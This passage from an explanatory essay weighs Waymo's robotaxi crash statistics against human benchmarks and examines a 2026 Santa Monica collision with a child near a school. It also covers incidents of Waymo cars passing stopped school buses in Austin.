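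The choice of human rate matters as well. Koopman and Widen note that the deadliest type of road in Pennsylvania has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest. The fleet's rate and the human rate also have to count the same thing, whether that is deaths, crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo reports on its online safety hub that the United States had 1.9 reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A fleet whose cars crashed as often as everyone else's would look almost twice as dangerous if someone compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes.

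### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The first two rows are calculated from the reductions reported on the hub.

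| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Rear-end crash with an injury | 88 | 169 | 48% |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the drivers they are compared with. It isn't yet evidence about deaths, even after more than 250 million miles. The hub counts deaths together with serious injuries, and if even one of the three or so worst crashes was fatal, the simple calculation no longer applies. Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

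The comparison is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the government, and anyone can download the data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier, peer-reviewed version covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. IIHS, an American insurers' institute, also found fewer crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). It notes that companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo volunteers it, so nobody can calculate the same rates for Waymo's competitors.

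The benchmark averages all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. It leaves out motorways and adjusts for the districts where Waymo drives most, but not for the time of day. The figure for all injuries includes an estimate of the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The figure for serious injuries has no such correction, so it may understate how often human drivers have such crashes.

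Koopman and Widen's risk subsidy could explain part of the difference, but probably not much of it. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. The difference could also arise because robotaxis often have nobody inside to get hurt. But Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard.

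The figures also show no general shift of danger onto people outside cars, since pedestrian injuries fell by more than injuries overall. But the hub doesn't report injuries to children or wheelchair users separately, so a smaller group could be worse off without the table showing it.

### A collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was travelling empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of the last of five cars queueing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then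 walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before.

These findings don't include the speed of the impact or the probable cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* said the investigators had cleared the robotaxi of recklessness, but the published findings don't include that conclusion. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has opened its own investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

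The other speeds come from Waymo, which reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes a model driver of this kind, one who never makes the most common human errors. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because real drivers sometimes look away.

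Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model covers how a driver reacts once the child is visible but leaves out whether the driver should already have slowed down. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check of how much the approach mattered. Steady braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed:

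$$v_{\text{impact}}^2=v_{\text{approach}}^2-c$$

For the robotaxi, *c* is 17² − 6², or 253. For the model driver, who brakes later, it is 17² − 14², or 93. The calculations assume that the girl appears at the same distance each time. The faster a car is going, the more ground it covers before it starts to brake, so some of the results are only limits.

| Driver | Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
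| Robotaxi | 17 mph | under 6 mph (Waymo's account) |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | about 14 mph (Waymo's model) |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 23 mph or more |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 11 mph or less |
| Attentive human | 9 mph | no contact |
| Robotaxi | 15 mph | no contact |

The comparison depends on which human driver we choose. An attentive person driving at the legal limit would have hit the girl far harder than the robotaxi did, and one who had slowed to 15 mph might still have hit her harder. Koopman's careful driver would clearly have done better only by slowing to a crawl, moving over or taking another street. Many parents would say that a careful driver slows to a crawl beside a queue of cars outside a school, but that is a judgement about care, which can't be derived from Waymo's model. The new UN standard refers to a careful and competent driver, so a model of quick reactions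 covers only part of it.

The girl's minor injuries are weak evidence of how well the car was driving. If she had stepped out half a second later, the robotaxi might have hit her at close to 17 mph. It would have stopped in time if she had stepped out a little earlier, and hardly anyone would have heard of the incident. Koopman writes that the girl, her family and Waymo all got lucky.

The risk on the approach was the same in all these versions. The car had just stopped at the school, during drop-off, and was passing a line of vehicles that hid anyone stepping out between them. A child appearing there needs little explanation, so on Martin Smith's account people have a right against this kind of risk, however rarely it leads to a collision. Slowing down would also have been a small burden, since covering 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer and the car had no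 passengers to delay.

It would be outcome bias to pick 15 mph as the right speed because it would have prevented this crash. Another child might have stepped out closer to the car. But the case for going slower doesn't depend on what happened to this girl, and on the facts so far it looks strong. Waymo's robotaxi may have reacted better than any human could, in a fleet that injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and still have been going too fast past a school.

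### Danger without a crash

Regulators sometimes act before anyone is hurt. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car was among six vehicles that passed a stopped school bus. There was no crash. The city's school district has reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, including one two days later with a bus on a special-needs route. In November the highway safety agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Such a query normally examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem.

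Waymo responded to earlier criticism by saying that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that it was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. Koopman thinks the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse. The crash table can't settle this, because a few dozen illegal passes add nothing to it unless one ends in a collision. Someone who judged the cars only by their crashes would therefore find no fault with how they drive around school buses. Counting illegal passes would reveal the danger much sooner and show whether a software update had reduced it.
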